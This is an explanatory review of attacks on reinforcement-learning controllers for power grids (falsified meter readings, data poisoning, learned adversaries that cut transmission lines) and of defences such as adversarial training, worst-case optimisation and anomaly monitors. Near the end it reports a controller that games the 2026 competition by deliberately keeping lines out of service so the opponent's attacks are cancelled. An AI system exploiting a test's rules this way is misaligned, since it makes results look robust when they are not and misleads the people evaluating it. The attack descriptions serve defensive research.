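# Defending reinforcement learning controllers in energy systems: adversarial training, robust policies and anomaly detection

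## Reinforcement learning controllers and the ways they can be attacked

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, guided by a numerical score. In energy systems, researchers have used it to train controllers that regulate voltage, charge and discharge batteries, switch transmission lines and schedule heating and cooling. Conventional control methods need a model of how the system behaves, but an RL controller can learn from historical data, a simulator or the live system. This is much of its appeal for increasingly complex grids, as Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) explain in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

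Most modern RL controllers store what they have learned in a neural network (hence "deep" RL), and small, well-chosen changes to a neural network's inputs can greatly change its output. A controller can send harmful commands to real equipment if an attacker falsifies its readings or if the grid no longer behaves like its training simulator. A defence should keep the controller useful in those conditions without worsening its performance in normal operation.

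### How a learned voltage controller works

A distribution network is the part of the grid that carries power from substations to homes and businesses. Its voltage has to stay close to a nominal value, typically within 5%, according to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026). Engineers usually write voltages "per unit" (p.u.), as fractions of the nominal value, so this range is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. Solar generation tends to push the voltage up, and heavy demand pulls it down.

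The network operator can correct voltage with several devices. Smart inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, can inject or absorb reactive power, the part of the power flow that does no net work but strongly affects voltage. Capacitor banks supply reactive power when switched on. Tap changers adjust a transformer's turns ratio in small steps, and batteries can absorb or supply power.

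Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained an RL controller to set all of these devices on a simulated network of 123 buses. A bus is a point where lines, loads or generators meet. Twenty of the buses have solar systems with smart inverters. Once an hour, the controller takes in a list of numbers and returns a setting for every device. Each inverter gets a level between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.1, and each capacitor bank is either on or off. Each tap changer gets one of 33 positions, and each battery gets one of 33 charging or discharging levels.

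The *state* is the true condition of the network at a given moment. Chung and Zhang describe it by the voltage at every bus, the charge in each battery and the previous settings of the other devices. The *observation* is the set of readings that reaches the controller, which normally matches the state closely unless a meter fails or someone tampers with the data. The *action* is the full set of device settings for the next hour, and the *policy* is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action.

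After each action, the training program computes a *reward*. In Chung and Zhang's design, this is the negative sum of penalties for voltages away from nominal, operating the devices and power lost in the lines. A day's score is therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study with the grid operator ISO New England, describes a coarser reward. The controller receives a bonus if every bus voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., a penalty if any falls outside that range but all stay between 0.8 and 1.2 p.u., and a much larger penalty for anything worse.

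The choice of reward directly affects equipment wear. With a reward that covered only voltage, one of Shi and colleagues' agents made 16 or 17 tap-changer moves in 98% of its 10,000 test cases. After they added a bonus for every device left alone, that agent's most common number of moves fell to 10.

Together these pieces form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In voltage control, the power flow equations determine most of the transition, while changes in load and sunshine add randomness.

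A plain MDP assumes that the controller receives the true state. The general survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the partially observable MDP, which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in a given state. This model suits a real grid better, because meters are noisy and never cover everything.

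Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Chung and Zhang set the discount factor γ at 0.995, so a penalty in the last hour of the day still weighs about 89% as much as the same penalty in the first. Many algorithms work through an intermediate quantity, the action value Q(s, a), which is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, which on average over the possible next states reads

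Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next action a′.

Training adjusts the neural network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree over many simulated hours. An attacker with a copy of the network can also use the action value, Q, to calculate which small change in the readings would lead the controller to choose an action with a low Q.

Four learning algorithms recur in work on energy systems:

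- Double deep Q-network (DDQN) estimates Q for a fixed menu of actions and picks the highest, with a second copy of the network to curb overestimates.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous settings by training one network to output an action and another to score it.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) also pairs an acting network with scoring networks, and adds a bonus for randomness so that training keeps exploring.
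- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, limits how far any single update can move it, and works with both discrete and continuous actions.

### Four points of attack or failure

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. For a controller on a power network, asking which part of the installation has gone wrong is more practical, and there are four main candidates.

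The readings are the most exposed to attack. In the voltage example, an attacker who makes a bus at 1.04 p.u. appear to be at 0.96 can cause the controller to raise a voltage that is already high. Engineers call this kind of tampering false data injection. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that some communication protocols common in energy systems let an intruder on the local network alter measurements in transit, which takes less access than seizing the controller. Ordinary faults, such as a drifting sensor or a missing message, produce a similar mismatch between the readings and the actual state of the system.

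Physical equipment can also change while the controller's readings remain accurate. When a line trips, a capacitor bank sticks or a battery loses capacity, the same action has a different effect, so the transition probabilities of the MDP no longer match those in training. Shi and colleagues tested a mild version of this by training agents on grid models with errors of up to 20% in line impedance (how strongly each line resists the flow of current) and then testing them on the accurate model. The agents still brought voltages back into the band, although the errors could increase power losses. Those errors were random, and an attacker who chooses which line to cut sets a harder test.

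Schott and colleagues distinguish *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with training data and so corrupts the policy before the controller goes into service, from *evasion*, in which the attacker alters the inputs of a trained controller. A poisoned policy can act wrongly on correct readings, so checking the meters would not reveal the fault.

When several controllers share a network, each can be a risk to the others. If two agents control the inverters on neighbouring feeders, each agent's actions form part of the other's environment. A compromised agent can then harm its neighbours by taking harmful actions or reporting false information. If the agents train together, it can also affect what the others learn.

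### What the attacker knows and how much the attacker can change

A *white-box* attacker can read the controller's internal parameters and use them to compute the most damaging change to its inputs. A *black-box* attacker lacks that access but can still be effective. Broda-Milian and colleagues gave a black-box attacker only a record of a battery controller's past observations and actions, which the attacker used to train an imitation of the controller and design an attack against it. This attack needed larger distortions than the white-box attack to achieve a similar effect.

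The same authors defend white-box tests because they put an upper bound on the risk, and a designer who knows the worst case can decide whether to accept it. The bound holds only if the test attack is close to the worst one possible. An *adaptive* attack, designed with knowledge of both the controller and its defence, may do more damage than a standard white-box attack that ignores the defence.

Every such test also needs a limit on the size of the change, called the *perturbation budget*, because an attacker with unlimited control over the readings could make any network look like any other. The budget δ usually applies to each reading separately, so no entry in the list of changes η may exceed δ in either direction. Chung and Zhang allow a δ of 0.1 on voltage magnitudes. If this is in per-unit terms, a bus at 1.00 could appear anywhere from 0.90 to 1.10, a range twice as wide as the permitted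 band.

Other studies use much smaller budgets. *QSTAformer* (2025), which studies a voltage stability classifier rather than a controller, uses 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 p.u., based on the normal error range of grid sensors. Neither choice is wrong, because a small budget represents an attacker who hides within measurement noise and a large one represents an attacker who accepts a higher chance of discovery. But a claim that a controller "withstands attack" means little without the budget, since a result at 0.01 gives no assurance at 0.1.

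The effect of an attack is the difference between a controller's *clean performance*, with no attack and no unusual disturbance, and its *attacked performance*, under a stated attack with a stated budget. Chung and Zhang's undefended controller had a clean reward of −7.11 per simulated day. Their stronger white-box attack lowered the reward to −19.96 and raised the number of voltage violations over 50 test days from 650 to 5,437. Even without an attacker, this controller let voltages leave the band somewhere on the network about once every two hours.

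Defences can make a controller perform worse when it is not under attack. This loss is called *conservatism*, and it occurs when designers prepare a policy for worse conditions than actually occur. For example, a voltage controller built to tolerate large reading errors might hold every bus near the middle of the band, causing extra switching and higher losses even on days without an attack. How much conservatism is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, which the operator has to judge because training cannot determine it.

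### Three families of defence

One family of defenses, called adversarial training, exposes the controller to attacks during simulated operation. A second program alters the readings within a set limit or disconnects a power line, and the training algorithm updates the policy based on the results. Over thousands of episodes, the policy learns actions that still work when the inputs are wrong. Researchers often model the altered readings with a state-adversarial Markov decision process (MDP), in which the grid evolves normally but the controller receives a distorted version of its state. Wu and colleagues note that the computing time required can make the method impractical where resources are limited. Training against one kind of attack also doesn't guarantee protection against another.

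Another family optimises for the worst case in a set. The designer first writes down everything that might plausibly vary, such as the error in each solar forecast or the range of possible transition probabilities (a robust MDP, in the latter case). This is the *uncertainty set*. The method then looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is as good as possible. Schott and colleagues write the problem as

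min over π of max over δ in Δ of J(π, δ),

where J is the expected cost of policy π under disturbance δ and Δ is the set of allowed disturbances (here δ means the disturbance itself, no longer the budget). An exact solution would carry a real guarantee, because no member of the set could push the expected cost above the computed value. The guarantee stops at the edge of the set, though, and a designer who widens the set for safety tends to make the policy more conservative. With large neural networks an exact solution is usually out of reach. Researchers then approximate the inner maximum with a simulated opponent, at which point the method looks very much like adversarial training.

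The remaining family of defenses detects problems and responds to them. These defenses can leave the policy unchanged and place a monitor in front of it. The monitor compares incoming readings with the laws of physics or with patterns in past data, as control rooms have long done in bad data detection. If a reading looks wrong, the system can discard it, replace it with an estimate, or hand over to a *fallback controller*, a simpler and trusted rule. One practical advantage is that an operator can add the monitor to a controller already in service. The drawbacks are false alarms that sideline a healthy controller, attacks that stay below the detection threshold, and any efficiency lost while the fallback is in charge.

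The categories of defence are not strict. Wu and colleagues also include competitive training and defensive distillation, and a single system can combine a hardened policy with a monitor.

### When reinforcement learning is the defender

A good deal of research on RL and grid security uses the RL agent to defend the grid, rather than studying attacks on the agent itself. Gautam (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Power and Energy Systems*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts the uses of deep RL for resilience into five groups, one of which is communications and cybersecurity. Chung and Zhang describe an example in which a PPO agent re-tunes the healthy solar inverters after an attacker has manipulated others, which restores the balance of voltages across the network.

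In those experiments, the attack targets ordinary equipment settings, and the experimenters assume that the agent works as intended. Protecting a learned controller means dropping that assumption. Titles and abstracts can be unclear about which component the experimenters attacked, so it helps to check. An RL agent that runs a defence is also a learned controller, and an attacker can falsify its readings too.

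### How far these controllers have got beyond simulation

Most evidence on RL in energy systems comes from simulators. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which covers RL for connected devices including building controls, attributes this to large installations, expensive experiments and the danger of a failed deployment.

In transmission, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of RL for reconfiguring grid connections, identifies the gap between test cases in the simulator Grid2Op and real power grids as a significant open challenge. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark with contributors from the grid operators RTE France, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, concludes that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty and hard physical limits of real systems.

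Shi and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2024, although they too called practical deployment "nascent". On a detailed model of the New England grid, their agent corrected voltage violations in a single step after ten combinations of line outages absent from its training.

Chubu Electric Power Grid has used learned voltage control in live operation in the Nagano region of Japan since 16 May 2023, according to *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026). Its engineers calculated the best settings from a year of historical data and trained a model to reproduce them, and the model assists human operators. This suggests that a utility will accept a learned model in its control room, but it is weak evidence about policies learned by trial and error.

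RL proper has had a few real trials in buildings. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) cites one from 2022 in which RL agents ran the cooling of two large commercial buildings and cut electricity use for heating, ventilation and air conditioning by a reported 9–13%. The paper reports no known real-world deployment with several cooperating RL agents. If that was correct, there was no field installation as of May 2025 on which to test attacks against groups of learned energy controllers.

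The most informative trial took place on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a PPO controller with the factory's ordinary rule-based control over 90 days in simulation and three days on the real equipment. The controller ran two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store, and nobody attacked it in either test.

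| Measure | Rule-based, simulated | RL, simulated | Rule-based, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of heat and power units (h; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

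In simulation, the RL controller was 18% cheaper than the rule-based controller and kept closer to the target temperature. On the real network, it was about 4% more expensive and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. This happened even though the team had calibrated the simulator against measured data, with errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over a two-day check. The trial lasted only three days and the real runs started from different conditions, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Even so, such a large gap between simulation and reality, with no attacker involved, is a reason to treat small differences between defences in simulation as provisional.

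The factory controller had simple protection: a mask on its actions enforced a minimum runtime of three hours for the heat and power units, and the building automation system restored rule-based control whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range. Many RL designs for voltage regulation have no comparable protection during training, according to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*. A fallback like the factory's protects much better against a bad policy than against bad data. The buffer temperature that triggers it is also an input to the RL controller, so a falsified reading could both mislead the controller and keep the fallback from taking over.

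## Transmission line outages: training against an opponent that cuts lines

When a transmission line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts onto other lines, and an action that was harmless before the outage may now overload one of them. The meters still read correctly, so a monitor that looks for tampered data would detect nothing. One possible defence is to cut lines during training so that the controller learns to run a damaged grid.

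*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) and *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) are two early studies that trained controllers against an opponent that cuts lines. Both used the same family of simulated grids. *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that falsified readings can also mislead controllers of this type, but the attacker considered here attacks only the lines.

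### The competition grid and the N-1 rule

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which participants' programs operate a transmission grid simulated with Grid2Op, a Python module. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the 2019 edition used a grid with 20 lines and 5 generators, and the 2020 edition used one with 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators. The 2020 grid is about a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network.

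Every five minutes, the controller can connect or disconnect lines and change generators' output (redispatch). It can also rearrange a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors where lines, loads and generators meet, and moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the routes power can take. Rearranging a substation costs almost nothing compared with paying a generator to change its output, but the number of options makes it difficult to choose a layout. Pan and colleagues count about 10²¹ possible layouts for the 59-line grid.

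The controller's main job is to keep every line below its thermal limit, the current at which it starts to overheat. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg et al., 2026) describes the 2026 version of the benchmark, in which protection equipment disconnects a line if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if the current exceeds twice the limit. Each disconnection pushes more power onto the remaining lines, so one overload can cascade into a blackout.

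The 2020 competitions scored controllers from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout earned −100, doing nothing earned 0, and completing the scenario earned 80. Controllers could earn up to 20 more points by lowering operating costs.

Grid operators guard against cascades with the *N-1 rule*, which requires the system to keep operating normally after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power plant. (N-2 and N-3 mean the loss of two or three elements.) Omnes and colleagues extend the rule so that the grid must be ready for a loss at every moment, and its layout after the loss must remain acceptable for the hours that follow.

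Operators traditionally check the rule by simulating each possible loss on a forecast of the coming hours. Omnes and colleagues argue that operators no longer have time to simulate every loss, because they are moving from updates every three hours to every 15 minutes. A trained controller would do most of the computing in advance.

### The max-min objective, and why neither study solved it

Write θ for the controller's parameters, θ′ for those of an opponent that cuts lines, and J(θ, θ′) for the total reward the controller can expect when the two meet. The ideal controller solves

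max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′).

The inner step finds the most damaging opponent for a given controller, and the outer step picks the controller that performs best against its own most damaging opponent. As with other worst-case methods, an exact solution would guarantee a minimum level of performance against every opponent subject to the same limits.

The usual way to approach this problem is *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which trains the two sides in turn. The opponent learns against a frozen controller, then the controller learns against a frozen opponent, and the cycle repeats. Both early studies instead fixed the opponent and trained only the controller, which leaves the simpler problem

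max over θ of J(θ, θ′), with θ′ fixed.

Omnes and colleagues had to settle the opponent's behaviour beforehand because they were designing it for a competition. They considered training an opponent, but this would have required a set of reliable and varied controllers to train it against. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments outside the power sector in which alternating training converged slowly and gave no extra robustness, and they leave the full problem to future work.

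With a fixed opponent, the task becomes ordinary RL in a harder environment. The guarantee no longer holds, because a different opponent may cut a line at a moment that never came up in training.

### A random opponent that favours heavily loaded lines

The opponent that Omnes and colleagues built for the 2020 NeurIPS competition cuts one line in each 24-hour period, at a random time. The line stays out for four hours, and the controller cannot reconnect it sooner. The opponent can attack only ten of the 59 lines, all of which also go out for scheduled maintenance.

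The designers wanted the attacks to be dangerous but also spread fairly evenly over the ten lines. Their opponent therefore picks line i at time t with a probability proportional to

ρ(i, t) / α(i),

where ρ is the line's current as a share of its thermal limit and α is the average of that share over time. Suppose one line usually runs at 40% of its limit and now carries 80%, while another always runs at 90%. The first has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, so the opponent is twice as likely to cut the line that is unusually busy.

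Omnes and colleagues then ran four of the top competition entries and two simple baselines with and without this opponent. One entry, zenghsh3, came from an earlier competition without an opponent, held at the 2020 World Congress on Computational Intelligence (WCCI). The other three came from the NeurIPS competition, whose environment included the opponent.

| Controller | Competition it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Share of score lost |
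|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | NeurIPS (opponent) | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS (opponent) | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS (opponent) | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI (no opponent) | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| Reconnects lines only | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |
| Does nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

The three NeurIPS entries kept much more of their score, and they also did better than zenghsh3 on the grid without an opponent. This fits the idea that training with outages helps, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong controller from the competition without an opponent, which is too few for a firm conclusion. The entries also came from different teams using different algorithms, so the opponent was only one of many differences between them. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' review,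 repeats the claim that training with an opponent produces more robust controllers, but it cites this same comparison and so adds no independent evidence.

A competition score reflects both how well a controller prepares for an outage and how well it recovers from one. To measure preparation alone, Omnes and colleagues designed an N-1 score. At every step of a scenario, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines in turn and checked for overloads before the controller could respond. A line scored 1 if its loss caused no overload anywhere and 0 if it did. They then added up the results with weights that fall exponentially from the worst result to the best, so that the worst 20% of lines carry 95% of the weight. One dangerous line removes roughly three-quarters of the maximum score, and two remove 95%. The score is therefore close to a pure worst-case test, but it still gives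 some credit for the other lines.

Across 24 one-week scenarios, rl_agnet had the highest N-1 score almost all the time. Losing any of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the baseline that only reconnects lines. The other two NeurIPS entries did about as well as that baseline, despite their far higher competition scores. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two rely on recovering after a line is lost, but did not measure this. So of the three controllers trained with outages, only rl_agnet learned to prepare for them. In several scenarios with heavy demand, no controller stayed secure throughout.

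### An opponent trained to cause blackouts

Pan and colleagues replaced the random opponent with a learned one. They held a controller fixed and used PPO to train a second program to choose which line to cut, rewarding it with the negative of the controller's reward. This adversary could cut a line once every 50 steps, or a little over four hours, nearly six times as often as the competition opponent. It could target only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout whatever the controller did.

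They attacked the winners of both 2020 competitions. The NeurIPS winner, which they call the PARL-agent, is almost certainly the entry that Omnes and colleagues list as rl_agnet. Without attacks, it ran the grid for all 864 steps of the test, or three days. With random cuts every 50 steps it lasted 104 steps on average, and against the learned adversary it lasted 7, about 35 minutes. Attacks had to be 50 steps apart, so one well-chosen cut was typically enough to end the run. The most robust controller in the earlier comparison was robust only to the kind and frequency of outage used in the competition.

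An attacker also did not need a copy of the target. Pan and colleagues trained adversaries against three different controllers and then tried each adversary on all three:

| Adversary trained against | Score of KAIST-agent | Score of NANYANG-agent | Score of D3QN baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.9 | 2.7 | −80.5 |
| KAIST-agent | −81.7 | −64.9 | −91.2 |
| NANYANG-agent | −49.2 | −50.6 | −92.2 |
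| D3QN baseline | −23.1 | −6.8 | −94.1 |

The KAIST-agent won the WCCI competition and the NANYANG-agent came third. The adversary trained against the KAIST-agent did more damage to the NANYANG-agent than the adversary trained against the NANYANG-agent itself. Pan and colleagues conclude that the stronger adversaries learn which lines are critical to the grid, rather than the peculiarities of one controller. Keeping a controller's code secret is therefore a weak protection against this attack. Normal performance is also a poor guide to robustness. In the table, the KAIST-agent did far better than the NANYANG-agent on an intact grid but scored lower against two of the three adversaries.

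### Fine-tuning the controller against that opponent

The defence in Pan and colleagues' study starts from a controller that already works. They first trained the KAIST-agent for 100 epochs (rounds of training) with no adversary, because training from random initial parameters under attack proved difficult. They then trained it for another 100 epochs with a fixed adversary in the loop. At each step:

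1. The adversary observes the grid and, if 50 steps have passed since its last attack, may cut a line.
2. The simulator computes the new power flows.
3. The controller observes the damaged grid and chooses its action.
4. The simulator moves on and records the reward.

After each batch of simulated operation, the training algorithm adjusts the controller's parameters to raise its reward. The adversary's parameters never change.

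Pan and colleagues repeated this with three adversaries: the learned one, one that cuts lines at random, and a weighted-random one modelled on the competition opponent. They trained three controllers of each kind and tested them on ten scenarios. On this scale, doing nothing on an unattacked grid scores 0.

| Adversary in training | No attack | Random cuts | Weighted-random cuts | Learned adversary |
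|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
| Weighted-random | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Training against the learned adversary reduced the damage in the last column by about a fifth. The undefended controller's score fell by about 118 points under attack, and the defended controller's fell by about 95 from a higher starting point. The gain in operating time was larger. The defended controller kept the grid running for an average of 333 steps (about 28 hours), compared with 46 steps (under four hours) for the undefended one. But the defended controller still scored −39.0, worse than doing nothing on an intact grid, and on average it lost the grid on the second day of a three-day test. The practical value of this delay depends on whether human operators could use the extra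 day to restore lines or take over.

Training with random outages did not protect controllers against the learned adversary. Both groups trained this way scored slightly below the undefended group in the last column, although with only three controllers per group the difference may be partly chance. Their scores against weighted-random cuts did improve by about 20 points. This matters for the competition results because an opponent that cuts lines at random rarely finds the few cuts that bring the grid down, so a controller trained against it gets too little experience of those cuts to learn how to handle them.

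The clean score rose from 41.2 to 56.3, which is surprising because the defence should in theory make a controller more cautious. The defended controller had no blackouts in the ten unattacked scenarios, while every other version had at least one. The undefended controller was evidently not yet good at ordinary operation, which already included maintenance outages, so harder training could improve it. A controller that already completed every scenario would have less to gain, and its clean score might fall, as is usual with this kind of defence.

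Longer training may also explain some of the improvement. The defended controllers trained for 200 epochs in total, and Pan and colleagues do not state whether the undefended one received a second 100 epochs without an adversary. The controllers in the two middle rows went through the same fine-tuning with weaker adversaries, and their clean scores rose by only 1.0 and 3.7 points. Extra training is therefore unlikely to account for the whole 15-point gain, but confirming this would require testing an undefended controller trained for 200 epochs.

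A more serious gap is that Pan and colleagues report no test in which a new adversary learned to attack the defended controller. The adversary in the last column is the one the controller trained against, so −39.0 is probably an optimistic estimate of its performance against an adaptive attacker. The controller's better scores against random cuts do show that it learned more than a response to one opponent.

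The defended controller takes no longer to make each decision, since it has the same form as before. Training requires more computation because the adversary must be trained too. Neither early study counted switching operations, so the effect on circuit-breaker wear is unknown.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

A more recent method comes closer to the full max-min problem by training the defender and attacker at the same time. *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests it on the IEEE 30-bus and 118-bus systems with the loss of one to three elements. Wei's doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, *Resilient Power System Operation with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the method in detail.

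Each hour, the defender sets the generators' output and voltages and decides how much demand to disconnect in advance (load shedding) so that the grid can survive the next attack. The attacker then chooses which lines or generators to remove. Unlike in L2RPN, the defender does not switch lines.

Both programs use soft actor-critic (SAC), with a continuous version for the defender's settings and a discrete one for the attacker's targets. The attacker sees the defender's planned settings before it strikes, which makes the attack a demanding test of the defender. After the strike, a power flow calculation determines which parts of the grid are isolated, how far the surviving generators must adjust and how much demand goes unserved. The defender's reward is the negative of its costs before and after the attack, with a large penalty for breaking voltage or line limits. The attacker's reward is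 higher when demand goes unserved or the grid breaks its limits.

Training the attacker and defender simultaneously tends to be unstable, because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. In Wei's experiments the attacker learned faster at first, so he gave the defender an extra input during training, the attacker's own estimate of how much reward its attack would bring. With this input, violations of the grid's limits were about half as large.

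Wei tested four defenders against the same trained attacker on the 30-bus system with one element lost. The defenders used different learning algorithms, and each had trained alongside its own attacker.

| Defender trained with | Operating cost | Unserved energy (kWh) | Total cost including penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, against a SAC attacker (the proposed method) | 241.23 | 4.46 | 488.38 |
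| SAC, against a PPO attacker | 208.91 | 6.24 | 614.27 |
| PPO, against a PPO attacker | 201.13 | 9.38 | 811.48 |
| DDPG, against a deep Q-network attacker | 221.86 | 11.26 | 826.76 |

The proposed method had the lowest total cost, but its operating cost was the highest, between 9% and 20% above the others. The defender is conservative, paying more every hour to lose less when an element fails. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such failures happen and on the penalty for unserved energy, which Wei set at ten times the cost of the most expensive generator.

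The ranking is less reliable than the table suggests, because the winning defender had trained with the attacker used in this test, while the other three had never faced that type. All four defenders trained under attack, so the test compares learning algorithms and doesn't measure how much adversarial training adds. A comparison with ordinary optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest dispatch without preparing for line outages, gives a better indication of that benefit. When single lines tripped, the trained defender left less than 10 kWh of demand unserved, while the ordinary dispatch left more than 30 kWh at worst.

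Wei reports that the method again had the lowest total cost when two or three elements were lost, 26% and 32% below the next best method, respectively. But some of the supporting figures conflict. For the loss of two elements, the load shed in advance is 209.60 kWh in a table, more than either rival method shed, but 31.76 kWh in the accompanying discussion.

The gain in speed is easier to assess. Wei compared the trained defender with IPOPT, a conventional optimisation program, on the problem with one lost element:

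| Test grid | Method | Operating cost | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | IPOPT | 216.33 | 8.62 s |
| 30-bus | Trained defender | 217.94 | 0.15 s |
| 118-bus | IPOPT | 4,552.27 | 15.09 s |
| 118-bus | Trained defender | 4,596.64 | 0.84 s |

The defender was 18 to 56 times faster than IPOPT and cost about 1% more, but it broke some limits slightly, while IPOPT broke none. For decisions made once an hour, an operator could easily wait 15 seconds for the exact answer. The speed would matter more on much larger grids, or with two or three lines lost at once, where the number of combinations to check grows quickly.

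### When the opponent's rules decide the result

The design of the opponent has changed repeatedly since 2020. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the organisers of the 2021 competition worried that controllers would learn to predict the opponent, so they changed it from attacking exactly once per day to attacking at random times, about once per day on average. They also wanted to keep the opponent from being so aggressive that the task no longer resembled real operations.

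Other papers use more aggressive opponents. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the opponent acts at every step and targets lines above a loading threshold if there are any, to imitate a spreading disaster or a sustained attack. In the 118-bus tests of *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent can cut up to one line in each of three areas per step. A controller's score against one of these opponents is a poor predictor of its score against another.

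Krame Kadurha and colleagues found a loophole in the rules of the 2026 competition, which uses a 118-bus grid with 186 lines. The opponent attacks three regions separately, each about once every 32 hours, and is more likely to cut heavily loaded lines. The rules cancel an attack if any attackable line in that region is already out of service, so the team's controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region when the grid is lightly enough loaded.

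Over 764 test scenarios, this trick cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of scenarios completed from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the controller avoids attacks rather than withstanding them better. A real attacker could cut a different line, and the grid would then have less spare capacity because of the line held open. An RL controller trained in this environment could learn the same trick by trial and error, and its designers might mistake the result for robustness.

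The rule distorts comparisons in the other direction too. A simple program that reconnects every lost line completed 92 scenarios, while one that does nothing completed 152. Reconnecting a line exposes its region to attack again, so the first program faced 3,513 attacks and the second faced 1,226. Controllers given the same attack schedule can therefore face very different numbers of attacks, which makes their scores hard to interpret unless those numbers are also reported.

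Even without the trick, the team's controller was strong. Every five minutes it generates candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, without using a learned policy. It completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the competition's final test. In the competition runs, 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, which weakens the argument that simulation is too slow for real-time control, at least on a grid of this size. But its simulations do not include surprise outages, so this is not the exhaustive N-1 check that Omnes and colleagues considered too computationally demanding.

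The team had also tried adding learned components to earlier versions. A program that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, one that ranked the candidates only matched the hand-written formula, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They limit this finding to the models they tested and suggest training against several different adversaries next.

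## Falsified voltage readings: training on worst-case measurements

Unlike a line outage, tampering with voltage meters leaves the grid behaving as it did in training but gives the controller false readings of the grid's condition. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) was an early paper to show, on the IEEE 39-bus test grid, that altered measurements changed the actions of a learned voltage controller. Chung and Zhang test a defence that trains the controller on the most damaging false readings an attacker could compute.

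### What Volt-VAR control optimises

Volt-VAR control sets inverters, capacitor banks, tap changers and batteries to keep voltages within limits and line losses low. (VAR stands for volt-ampere reactive, the unit of reactive power.) The devices affect one another. For example, raising a tap changer near the substation lifts the voltage at every bus beyond it, including buses where solar panels have already pushed it up. According to *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021), exact optimisation is extremely hard on networks with thousands of buses because the power flow equations are nonlinear and many devices have only discrete positions.

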